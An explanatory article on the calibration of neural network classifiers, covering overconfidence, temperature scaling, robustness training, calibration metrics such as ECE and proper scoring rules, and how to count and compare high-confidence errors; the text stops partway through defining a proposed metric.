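# Classifier calibration after robustness training, and whether training on mistakes reduces high-confidence errors

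## What does it mean for a classifier to be confidently wrong?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example skin lesions into benign and malignant. Modern classifiers are usually neural networks, which return a number called confidence along with each answer. People tend to read this number as the chance that the answer is right, and they act on it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical system that passes its low-confidence images to a physician and handles the rest alone. In such a system, a physician spends a few minutes reviewing a low-confidence mistake, but nobody reviews a mistake made at 99% confidence.

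Several training methods aim to make classifiers robust, meaning they keep working on altered or unusual inputs. These methods also change the confidence classifiers assign to their predictions, but it is not obvious whether they raise or lower it, or whether the change is beneficial.

### From an image to a confidence

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and give it one photograph. Its last layer outputs one real number per class, called a logit. Suppose the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_k$ and dividing by the total:

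$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The predicted class is cat, with confidence 0.844. If the animal is a dog, the classifier is wrong with confidence 0.844. A high-confidence error is a wrong prediction with confidence at or above a stated threshold, so this one would not count if the threshold were 0.9.

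Nothing in the softmax makes 0.844 a real probability of being right. It guarantees positive numbers that sum to one, and that is all. The missing property is calibration, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence exceeds the accuracy it achieves: Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, give the case of a model that outputs 0.9 and is right 80% of the time, which makes it overconfident by 0.1 at that level. Underconfidence is the same gap with the opposite sign.

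A perfectly calibrated classifier still makes high-confidence errors. If it makes 1,000 predictions at confidence 0.95, about 50 should be wrong, and if none were, it would be underconfident. A single confident error is therefore not evidence of bad calibration. Good calibration also doesn't show that a classifier is useful. Suppose photographs are split evenly among cats and two other animals, and a program answers "cat" for every photograph with a confidence of one third. It is perfectly calibrated and never makes a high-confidence error, but it is useless because it can't tell the animals apart.

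### Why networks become overconfident

The modern concern with calibration starts with a 2017 paper in which Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an older five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet. Calibration was also worse in networks that were deeper or wider, used batch normalization (a rescaling of the signals inside the network), or had little weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Guo and colleagues do not claim that any of these factors causes poor calibration.

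The training loss is a likely cause. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the photograph above does show a cat, the loss is $-\ln 0.844 \approx 0.17$. Doubling all the logits, to 8, 4 and 2, leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.98 and lowers the loss to 0.02. The loss is then about eight times smaller, although the network is no better at recognizing cats.

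*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) explains this in general by splitting the vector of logits into a length and a direction. Increasing the length never changes the predicted class and never lowers the confidence, so training can reduce the loss on every correctly classified example by lengthening the vector. In the paper's measurements on CIFAR-10, the ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, the length kept growing during training, even for kinds of images that were not in the training data. The pressure to lengthen the vector never ends because, as *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) points out, cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the probabilities match the labels exactly, and a softmax never outputs exactly 1.

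Misclassified examples would limit this growth in the logits. If the photograph shows a dog, the loss is 2.17, and doubling the logits raises it to 4.02. On data with enough errors, scaling up the logits soon increases the total loss. But a large network can classify almost all of its training images correctly, which leaves few errors to limit the logits, and still misclassify new images often. Guo and colleagues observed this in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the network's probabilities were overfitting, and its loss on test images rose even as the share it misclassified fell from 29% to 27%.

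That account is probably right for large networks, but overconfidence must have other sources too. Bai and colleagues proved that plain logistic regression, which has one weight per input feature, is also overconfident. Their proof assumes conditions that favor good calibration: the data follow the logistic model, and the examples far outnumber the weights. The excess confidence shrinks roughly in proportion to the ratio of weights to examples, but it stays positive. They also built a different model that is underconfident at some confidence levels, so overconfidence isn't universal. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), who reviewed the field in *h-calibration*, still describe the link to overfitting as partly hypothesis, and they cite many negative reports on the training-time remedies based on it.

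### Newer networks

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found mostly evidence against the common belief, based on the 2017 result, that better networks are worse calibrated. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use the convolutions of a ResNet, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks. Within a family, larger models still tended to be slightly worse calibrated. The amount of pretraining data hardly mattered. For one ResNet-based model, a 300-fold increase left the calibration error at about 0.018 after temperature scaling, a correction explained below. Minderer and colleagues suspected that the differences in calibration came from the architecture itself.

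*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three more recent networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident rather than overconfident on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a larger calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). The heavy regularization in newer training recipes is a plausible cause, but the six networks compared differ in too many ways to confirm it. The pattern also did not hold cleanly on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation.

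Whether neural networks are overconfident depends on the network and the data. A 2017-style ResNet tends to be overconfident, so almost any training method that lowers its confidence will improve its calibration. The same method might worsen the calibration of ConvNeXt.

### Temperature scaling

If the trouble is that the logits are too long, the obvious repair is to shorten them. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

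$$\hat{q} = \max_k \, \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Setting $T = 2$ returns the stretched logits 8, 4 and 2 to 4, 2 and 1, and lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.844. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, while a temperature above 1 lowers it, and the class probabilities approach equality as the temperature increases. The order of the classes never changes, so predictions and accuracy stay the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear adjustment of the logits always preserves predictions.

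To choose $T$, an engineer freezes the trained network, runs it on labelled images held back from training, and picks the value that minimizes cross-entropy on them. The loss that caused the problem can also fix it because the network misclassifies some of the held-back images, and a single number is hard to overfit. Without those mistakes, the runaway stretching seen in training returns. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the network gets every held-back image right, the best temperature is zero, which means total certainty about everything.

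The method is crude but works well. It cut the calibration error of the 110-layer ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of ConvNeXt from 0.094 to 0.016. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a statistical test that Cox published in 1958.

Temperature scaling fits the temperature to held-back inputs, so it can be wrong under distribution shift, when the inputs a classifier meets in use differ from those used in training. Hekler and colleagues found that on badly corrupted versions of the ImageNet photographs, temperature scaling left EVA with a calibration error 0.034 higher than it had without scaling. This makes sense for an underconfident network, because the fit raises its confidence to match its accuracy on clean images, and the corruption then lowers that accuracy.

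Temperature scaling can reduce the number of high-confidence errors without correcting any of them. In the example above, dividing the logits by 2 lowers the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.98 to 0.844. This is below the threshold of 0.9, so the answer no longer counts as a high-confidence error, even though the classifier still labels the dog a cat.

### Training against mistakes

Robustness training is meant to change the network's answers themselves. Its several forms all train the network on inputs it would otherwise be likely to get wrong.

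An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the classifier gets it wrong; the change to an image can be too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training puts such examples into the training itself, with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

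$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $L$ the loss and $S$ the set of permitted alterations $\delta$, such as those that change no pixel by more than a small amount. The inner part searches for the permitted alteration that raises the loss most. In practice, the search repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss, then moves the image back into the permitted range if necessary. The outer part then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. Because this changes the weights, the search must start again for the next batch.

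Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the training images, such as crops, mirror images or noisy versions, or on mixtures of them. The alterations don't have to come from an adversary. The best-known mixing method is mixup, which *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes as training on convex combinations of inputs and labels. For example, a blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". Mixup directly affects what the network learns about confidence, because total certainty in one class is wrong for these blended images.

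Retraining on errors, the most literal approach, means running the classifier, collecting the inputs it got wrong, and training it further with those inputs added or given more weight. The mistakes come from ordinary inputs rather than ones constructed to cause errors, as in adversarial training, and whatever caused them is carried into the new training data.

### Where the mistakes come from

Some inputs are ambiguous. A blurred photograph may fit "cat" and "dog" about equally well, and careful people will disagree about its label. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls this data uncertainty. By definition, more training data does not reduce it, so the best a classifier can do with such an input is to be unsure.

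Ordinary training and calibration both make it harder for a classifier's confidence to reflect disagreement among annotators. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a toy problem in which annotators split 70 to 30 over one cluster of inputs, then kept only the majority label, as most datasets do. Temperature scaling gave $T = 0.62$, which made the network *more* confident. The calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn in proportion to the annotators' opinions.

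Other inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Valdenegro-Toro calls the uncertainty on these inputs model uncertainty, and more data of the right kind reduces it. Confidence should fall on such inputs, but often it doesn't. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a very common type of network is almost always highly confident far from its training data. Wei and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 network that assigned an unfamiliar image a confidence of 1.0. If retraining on errors reduces high-confidence errors at all, it should do so on inputs like these.

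Sometimes the label is wrong. Valdenegro-Toro counts this as data uncertainty too, but it deserves separate treatment here because a person can correct a wrong label but not a blurred photograph. In 2021, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images from scratch and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, including a suspension bridge labelled "pier". They also found that 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one class, so a single label for those images is at best incomplete.

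Wrong labels matter here because they are concentrated among the errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (a different Guo from the 2017 paper), ran 66 classifiers over the same validation images. According to a relabelling of those images, 11.1% had a wrong label. The share was 28% among the images that a single ResNet-50 got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Among the images whose official label received the least probability from the classifiers, 58% were mislabelled. A good share of the apparent confident errors on ImageNet are therefore likely to be correct answers marked wrong. Errors collected from another source could include more or fewer wrong labels than these validation images. Retraining on such a collection without checking it would teach the network any wrong labels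 it contains, such as "pier" for a suspension bridge.

Training on mistakes can reduce the number of high-confidence errors in different ways. The network may have learned to recognize the dog. It may have learned only this particular dog or this kind of alteration, so that confident errors persist or appear on other images. Or its logits may have shrunk, as they would under a higher temperature, lowering its confidence in correct answers as well as wrong ones.

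## How is calibration measured, and what do the measures miss?

Checking whether a classifier is right 80% of the time at confidence 0.8 requires many predictions at that confidence, because each one is either right or wrong. But a neural network rarely gives exactly the same confidence twice, so the usual solution is to sort predictions into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there.

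### Reliability diagrams and ECE

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) traces the practice of comparing predicted probabilities with outcomes to a table of rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. The table grouped six months of forecasts into ranges such as 10% to 20% and recorded how often it rained in each. A reliability diagram plots such a table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

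Here is an invented classifier that has made 1,000 predictions:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Right | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 150 | 0.85 | 0.75 | +0.10 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 455 | 0.97 | 0.91 | +0.06 |

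Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap in the last column, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. For the table, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.06. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here.

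A reliability diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds. In the example, the 0.8–0.9 bin is farthest from the diagonal, but the top bin contributes more to the ECE because it holds half the predictions. A histogram of the confidences beside the diagram shows these counts.

Unlike ECE, the signed version shows whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident, because it leaves out the absolute value. In *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), positive values mean overconfidence, so the signed ECE for the table is +0.05. However the predictions are binned, this number equals the mean confidence minus the overall accuracy, here 0.85 − 0.80. Underconfidence in one bin can offset overconfidence in another, but Chiron and colleagues consider this rare in practice because miscalibration tends to run in one direction.

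Reporting overconfidence and underconfidence separately is safer. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that calibration error splits exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. In the example, these are 0.055 and 0.005. Their sum is the ECE, and their difference is the signed version.

### Four faults of ECE

The same cancellation can happen inside a bin, where it is harder to notice. Suppose the top bin holds 100 predictions at confidence 0.91, all of them right, and 100 at confidence 0.99, of which 90 are right. The mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. But both groups are miscalibrated by 0.09, and all ten errors are at confidence 0.99.

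*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proved that, with unlimited data, binning can underestimate calibration error but not overestimate it. The paper also showed that for any choice of bins, there is a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. The gap is smaller for real networks, but still noticeable. For an ImageNet classifier recalibrated with Platt scaling, a close relative of temperature scaling, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

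Finer bins hold fewer predictions each, so chance has a larger effect on the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has a bin of 20 predictions at confidence 0.8, on average 16 will be right, but 14 or 18 would be unsurprising, and the average gap from chance alone is about 0.07. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out, which biases the estimate upward. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated classifiers whose true calibration error they knew, and found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated ones. Measured ECE therefore becomes less reliable as calibration methods improve.

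In one simulation, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 predictions, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected. The simulation spread confidences evenly between 0 and 1, which real networks don't do, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a difference of half a percentage point in ECE between two training methods is weak evidence unless it holds up over many training runs.

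The measured calibration error depends on the number of bins, and no single number is right. Errors cancel within bins when there are few of them, while chance gaps between confidence and accuracy inflate the total when there are many. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number grows with sample size. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

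Finally, ECE uses only the probability of the predicted class. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a medical system that assigns a 50% chance to a benign tumor, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to something else. ECE measures only whether the 50% is calibrated, although the patient may care more about the 10%. ECE also pools all the classes, so overconfidence about cats can offset underconfidence about dogs.

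Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, found that recalibrating an ImageNet classifier can reduce its ECE much more than its class-by-class calibration error. They used histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out images. This cut the ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015. When they computed the error for each class separately and averaged the results, it fell by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. ECE considers only the predicted class, which is appropriate for counting high-confidence errors. But it also pools all the classes, so a classifier with a low ECE may still make most of its confident errors on one or two of them.

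### Better estimates

The simplest fix is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions. Most networks give high confidence to most inputs, so the top one or two equal-width bins hold nearly all the predictions. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins consistently had less bias than equal-width ones, especially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where confidences are most skewed. Nixon and colleagues found that equal-mass bins also made the ranking of recalibration methods less dependent on the number of bins.

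To choose the number of bins, Roelofs and colleagues start with two and add more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They argue that a drop in accuracy at higher confidence is probably noise, and so shows that the bins have become too small. They also used calibration measures to choose among three recalibration methods for ten networks. Choosing by their measure gave the best method for seven networks, and choosing by standard ECE gave it for three.

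Another repair is to estimate how much of the gap is due to chance and subtract it. This idea comes from meteorology, and it is easiest to apply to squared gaps:

$$\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left[\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(B_m)\,(1-\text{acc}(B_m))}{|B_m|-1}\right]$$

Suppose 14 of 20 predictions at confidence 0.8 are right. The squared gap is 0.1² = 0.010, and the correction is 0.7 × 0.3 / 19 = 0.011. Subtracting the correction leaves slightly less than zero, so this bin gives no evidence of miscalibration, although it would contribute a gap of 0.10 to ordinary ECE. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of predictions needed for a good estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins when the correction is used, and linearly when it isn't.

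The 2026 estimator V-ECE measures calibration error without bins. It fits a correction to the classifier's probabilities on part of the labelled data, then measures how much the correction improves them on the rest. If the correction is poor, V-ECE detects only some of the miscalibration, so on average its estimate is at or below the true error. Berta and colleagues also show that no estimator can be unbiased, even in the simplest setting. In their tests on problems where the true error was known, V-ECE was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two classes and the most accurate of five for more than two.

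### Distance from calibration

Even with unlimited data, ECE can change abruptly when a classifier's outputs change only slightly. In an example based on one from Błasiok and colleagues, half of a set of photographs show cats and half show dogs, and a program outputs the probability that each one shows a cat. If it outputs 0.5 every time, it is perfectly calibrated. If it instead outputs 0.501 for cats and 0.499 for dogs, the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499, because all of the photographs at 0.501 are cats and none of those at 0.499 are. Binning makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of the number of bins. An even number of equal-width bins puts a boundary at 0.5 and gives an ECE of about one half, while an odd number puts all the photographs in the middle bin and gives zero.

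Their alternative is to ask how far the program's outputs are from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated program:

$$\text{dCE}(f) = \inf_{g \text{ calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - g(x)|$$

In the example, this distance is at most 0.001, because the program that always outputs 0.5 is that close. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

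Błasiok and colleagues call a measure consistent if it is bounded above and below by powers of the true distance from perfect calibration. ECE is not consistent. Even consistent measures give only a loose estimate of that distance. Błasiok and colleagues proved that a measure computed only from outputs and labels can't do better than a quadratic approximation, so a measured value of 0.01 may correspond to a true distance of around 0.1. To fix binned ECE, they suggest shifting the bin boundaries by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result. With 15 bins, that adds 0.067, which is more than the whole calibration error of many networks.

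Smooth ECE is a consistent measure that is easier to use. It scores each prediction as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then subtracts the confidence. At each confidence level, it averages these differences over all predictions, using a bell-shaped weight that gives more weight to predictions near that level. It then averages the absolute values of these smoothed gaps. The width of the bell replaces the number of bins, but users don't have to choose it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the method sets the width equal to the smooth ECE itself, which it finds by binary search. If the smooth ECE is 0.05, some random adjustment would make the outputs perfectly calibrated while moving them by at most 0.05 on average. In an example from Błasiok and Nakkiran, the smooth ECE was 0.138 ± 0.016, and the 15-bin ECE was 0.161.

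These repairs have not displaced the original. Writing in 2026, Valdenegro-Toro still describes ECE as the measure that scientific papers usually report.

### Proper scoring rules

All these measures, repaired or not, test calibration alone. Scoring rules instead grade each prediction against what turned out to be true. The two most common are log loss, which is another name for cross-entropy, and the Brier score:

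$$\text{log loss} = -\ln p_y \qquad\qquad \text{Brier score} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox, the Brier score is 0.04 if the animal is a cat and 1.50 if it is a dog.

Log loss and the Brier score differ most on high-confidence errors. Suppose a two-class classifier is wrong, and its confidence in the wrong answer rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. The log loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while the Brier score rises only from 1.96 to just under its maximum of 2. Because log loss has no maximum, a few extreme errors can dominate its average over a whole test set, which can't happen with the Brier score.

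Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. In the notation of *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025), a loss $\ell$ is proper if $\ell(q,q) \le \ell(p,q)$ for every report $p$ and every true distribution $q$, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p = q$. Suppose a blurred photograph has a 0.7 chance of showing a cat, and a program reports probability $p$. With squared error, the expected loss is $0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2$, which is smallest at $p = 0.7$. With absolute error, it is $0.7(1-p) + 0.3p = 0.7 - 0.4p$, which is smallest at $p = 1$. Absolute error therefore rewards false certainty and is not proper. ECE isn't a proper scoring rule either, as *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) notes, and a program can get a perfect ECE by reporting its overall accuracy as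 its confidence on every input, even if it could tell easy inputs from hard ones.

### What a proper score contains

A proper score mixes several things together, and it is possible to separate them. Let $r$ be 1 if a prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c$ be its confidence. Let $a(c)$ be the accuracy of all predictions with that confidence, and $q(x)$ the true chance that the prediction for input $x$ is right. Then the squared error of the confidence splits into three parts:

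$$\mathbb{E}[(c-r)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-a(c))^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(a(c)-q(x))^2]}_{\text{poor separation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(x)(1-q(x))]}_{\text{irreducible noise}}$$

The first part is the squared form of calibration error. The second, called grouping loss, is large when inputs with very different chances of being classified correctly get the same confidence. The third comes from inputs that are inherently ambiguous, and no choice of confidence can remove it. The second and third together make up refinement error.

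Berta and colleagues showed that calibration error is the amount by which the best possible correction of a classifier's outputs would reduce its loss, and refinement error is the loss that remains. They approximate both by measuring the loss on held-out data before and after temperature scaling. Distinguishing poor class separation from irreducible noise is harder, because it requires knowing how ambiguous each input is.

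### The classifier that is always 90% confident

If a classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero with any number of bins, and its signed error and distance from calibration are also zero. Yet in 1,000 predictions it makes 100 errors, all at confidence 0.9, and its confidence can't be used to distinguish them from the correct predictions.

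The table compares it with two other invented classifiers that are also right 900 times out of 1,000. The scores treat each confidence as the forecast probability that the prediction is right, so the Brier score here is the squared error from the decomposition above.

| Classifier | Predictions | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Errors at confidence 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 0.90 (900 right) | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 | 100 |
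| B | 800 at 0.99 (792 right), 200 at 0.54 (108 right) | 0 | 0.058 | 0.183 | 8 |
| C | 800 at 0.95 (792 right), 200 at 0.64 (108 right) | 0.052 | 0.061 | 0.207 | 8 |

If a physician reviews every prediction with confidence below 0.9, classifier A gives the physician nothing to review, and all 100 errors go unreviewed. With B or C, the physician reviews 200 cases, including 92 errors, and only 8 errors go unreviewed. A and B tie for best on ECE and C is worst, but A is worst on both proper scores.

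The proper scores don't show why A does badly. A may consistently misclassify some clear photographs, in which case the whole 0.090 comes from poor separation and a better classifier could reduce it. Or every photograph may be slightly ambiguous, with a true 0.9 chance that A is right, in which case the 0.090 is irreducible noise and A's confidences are the best possible. More training on mistakes could help in the first case but not the second.

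### Which measures to report together

A study of robustness training should report accuracy first, since a classifier that makes fewer errors will usually make fewer confident ones too. It should then report signed calibration error, since lowering confidence improves calibration only if the network was overconfident. If the study uses bins to estimate this error, it should use equal-mass bins, correct for chance, and state the number of bins and the size of the test set.

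The next measure is a proper score, computed both before and after temperature scaling. The score before scaling describes the network as trained. Scaling removes most of the calibration error with little computation, so the score after scaling mainly reflects refinement error. If robustness training improves only the score before scaling, fitting one number to the original network would have given the same benefit. A lower score after scaling shows that the training changed something temperature scaling can't, though that may be accuracy rather than separation.

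A proper score also averages over all predictions, so many mild errors and a few extreme ones can produce the same score. Counting the errors above a stated confidence threshold distinguishes the two cases, and a ranking measure such as AUROC shows whether confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. Classifier A has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, while B and C each have 0.90. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) adds sharpness, a measure of how informative the confidences are, to the reliability diagram. In its experiments, it was hard to choose between two recalibration methods using smooth ECE plots without sharpness.

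## How should high-confidence errors be counted and compared?

A number of high-confidence errors means little until someone divides it by something, and there are three reasonable choices. Suppose a classifier makes $n$ predictions. Of these, $E$ are wrong, $H$ have confidence at or above the threshold, and $W$ are both wrong and above the threshold. The possible rates are:

- $W/n$, confident errors as a share of all predictions
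- $W/E$, the share of errors that are confident
- $W/H$, the error rate among confident predictions

They are linked by an identity:

$$\frac{W}{n} \;=\; \frac{E}{n}\cdot\frac{W}{E} \;=\; \frac{H}{n}\cdot\frac{W}{H}$$

Here $E/n$ is the ordinary error rate, and $H/n$ is coverage, the share of predictions that pass the threshold.

A hospital deciding whether to install a system needs $W/n$, the rate of unreviewed mistakes across all patients. A patient whose scan has already passed the threshold cares about $W/H$, the fraction of such scans that the system gets wrong. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) distinguish these two measures in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, calling $W/n$ generalized risk and $W/H$ selective risk. $W/E$ is the fraction of mistakes that the threshold fails to catch, and it can be low even when the system makes many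 mistakes.

Papers often fail to distinguish these rates. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 contract-law cases and asked them to rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. The abstract describes the "High-Confidence Error Rate" as the percentage of incorrect verdicts given at 9 or above, which suggests $W/E$, but the formula divides by all 60 cases. Meta AI got 19 cases wrong, all at a confidence of 9 or above, so its rate is 31.7% by the formula and 100% as $W/E$. *TrustAgent-RFF* (2026), on identifying radio transmitters from their signals, uses the same name for $W/H$.

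A classifier that makes fewer confident errors can still have a higher error rate among its confident predictions. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reports errors made with confidence above 0.8 for two classifiers, Jev and Laya. On MASSIVE, a collection of requests to voice assistants, Jev made 43 of these errors and Laya made 27. But Jev made 735 confident predictions and Laya made 89, so their error rates among confident predictions were 6% and 30%.

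The share of errors that are confident is also hard to interpret without coverage, the share of all decisions that are confident. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models that decide whether a text contains a false or unsupported statement. The model gpt-6-luna made 47% of its errors at confidence 0.9 or more, compared with 10% for clef. But gpt-6-luna was that confident in 65% of its decisions, and clef in 25%. If confidence carried no information, the same percentages of their errors would be confident. Dividing each model's share of confident errors by its coverage gives 0.72 for gpt-6-luna and 0.40 for clef. Each ratio is approximately the error rate among confident decisions divided by the error rate among all decisions. Clef still does better on this measure, but by a factor of less than two rather than nearly five.

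### An improvement that makes things worse

Here is an invented classifier, tested on 10,000 inputs before and after retraining, with a threshold of 0.9:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 500 | 1,000 |
| Predictions above the threshold | 9,200 | 6,000 |
| Confident errors | 200 | 200 |
| Confident errors as a share of all predictions | 2% | 2% |
| Share of errors that are confident | 40% | 20% |
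| Error rate among confident predictions | 2.2% | 3.3% |

Retraining left the number of confident errors unchanged at 200 but added 500 low-confidence errors, which halved the share of errors that are confident. Reporting only that share could suggest that retraining had halved the problem. A physician who reviews every case below 0.9 confidence now has 4,000 cases to look at instead of 800, and the 200 confident errors still go unreviewed.

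The other two rates can mislead as well. A network that is never confident has no confident errors, and one that is confident only about the easiest inputs can have a very low error rate among confident predictions. Publishing all four counts is safest, because readers can then work out any of the rates.

It also helps to count errors at more than one confidence threshold. *CropCop* (2026), a paper on a plant disease classifier, reports 82 wrong predictions with confidence above 0.95, 18 above 0.99 and none above 0.999.

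### How many confident errors should there be?

In a calibrated classifier, a prediction at confidence $c$ has a chance of $1-c$ of being wrong, so the expected number of errors above the threshold is

$$\mathbb{E}[W] = \sum_{i:\,c_i \ge \tau} (1-c_i) = H\,(1-\bar c_H)$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold and $\bar c_H$ is the mean confidence above it. For 9,000 predictions at mean confidence 0.98, this gives 9,000 × 0.02 = 180 errors. Chance would usually keep the actual number within about 26 of that.

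Suppose the invented classifier's mean confidence above the threshold is 0.98 both before and after retraining. If it were well calibrated, we would expect 184 confident errors before retraining and 120 after. It made 200 each time, which is consistent with good calibration before retraining but far too many afterwards.

A proposal from May 2026 turns this kind of comparison into a single score. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, define the calibrated size ratio (CSR) as

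$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1-c_i}$$

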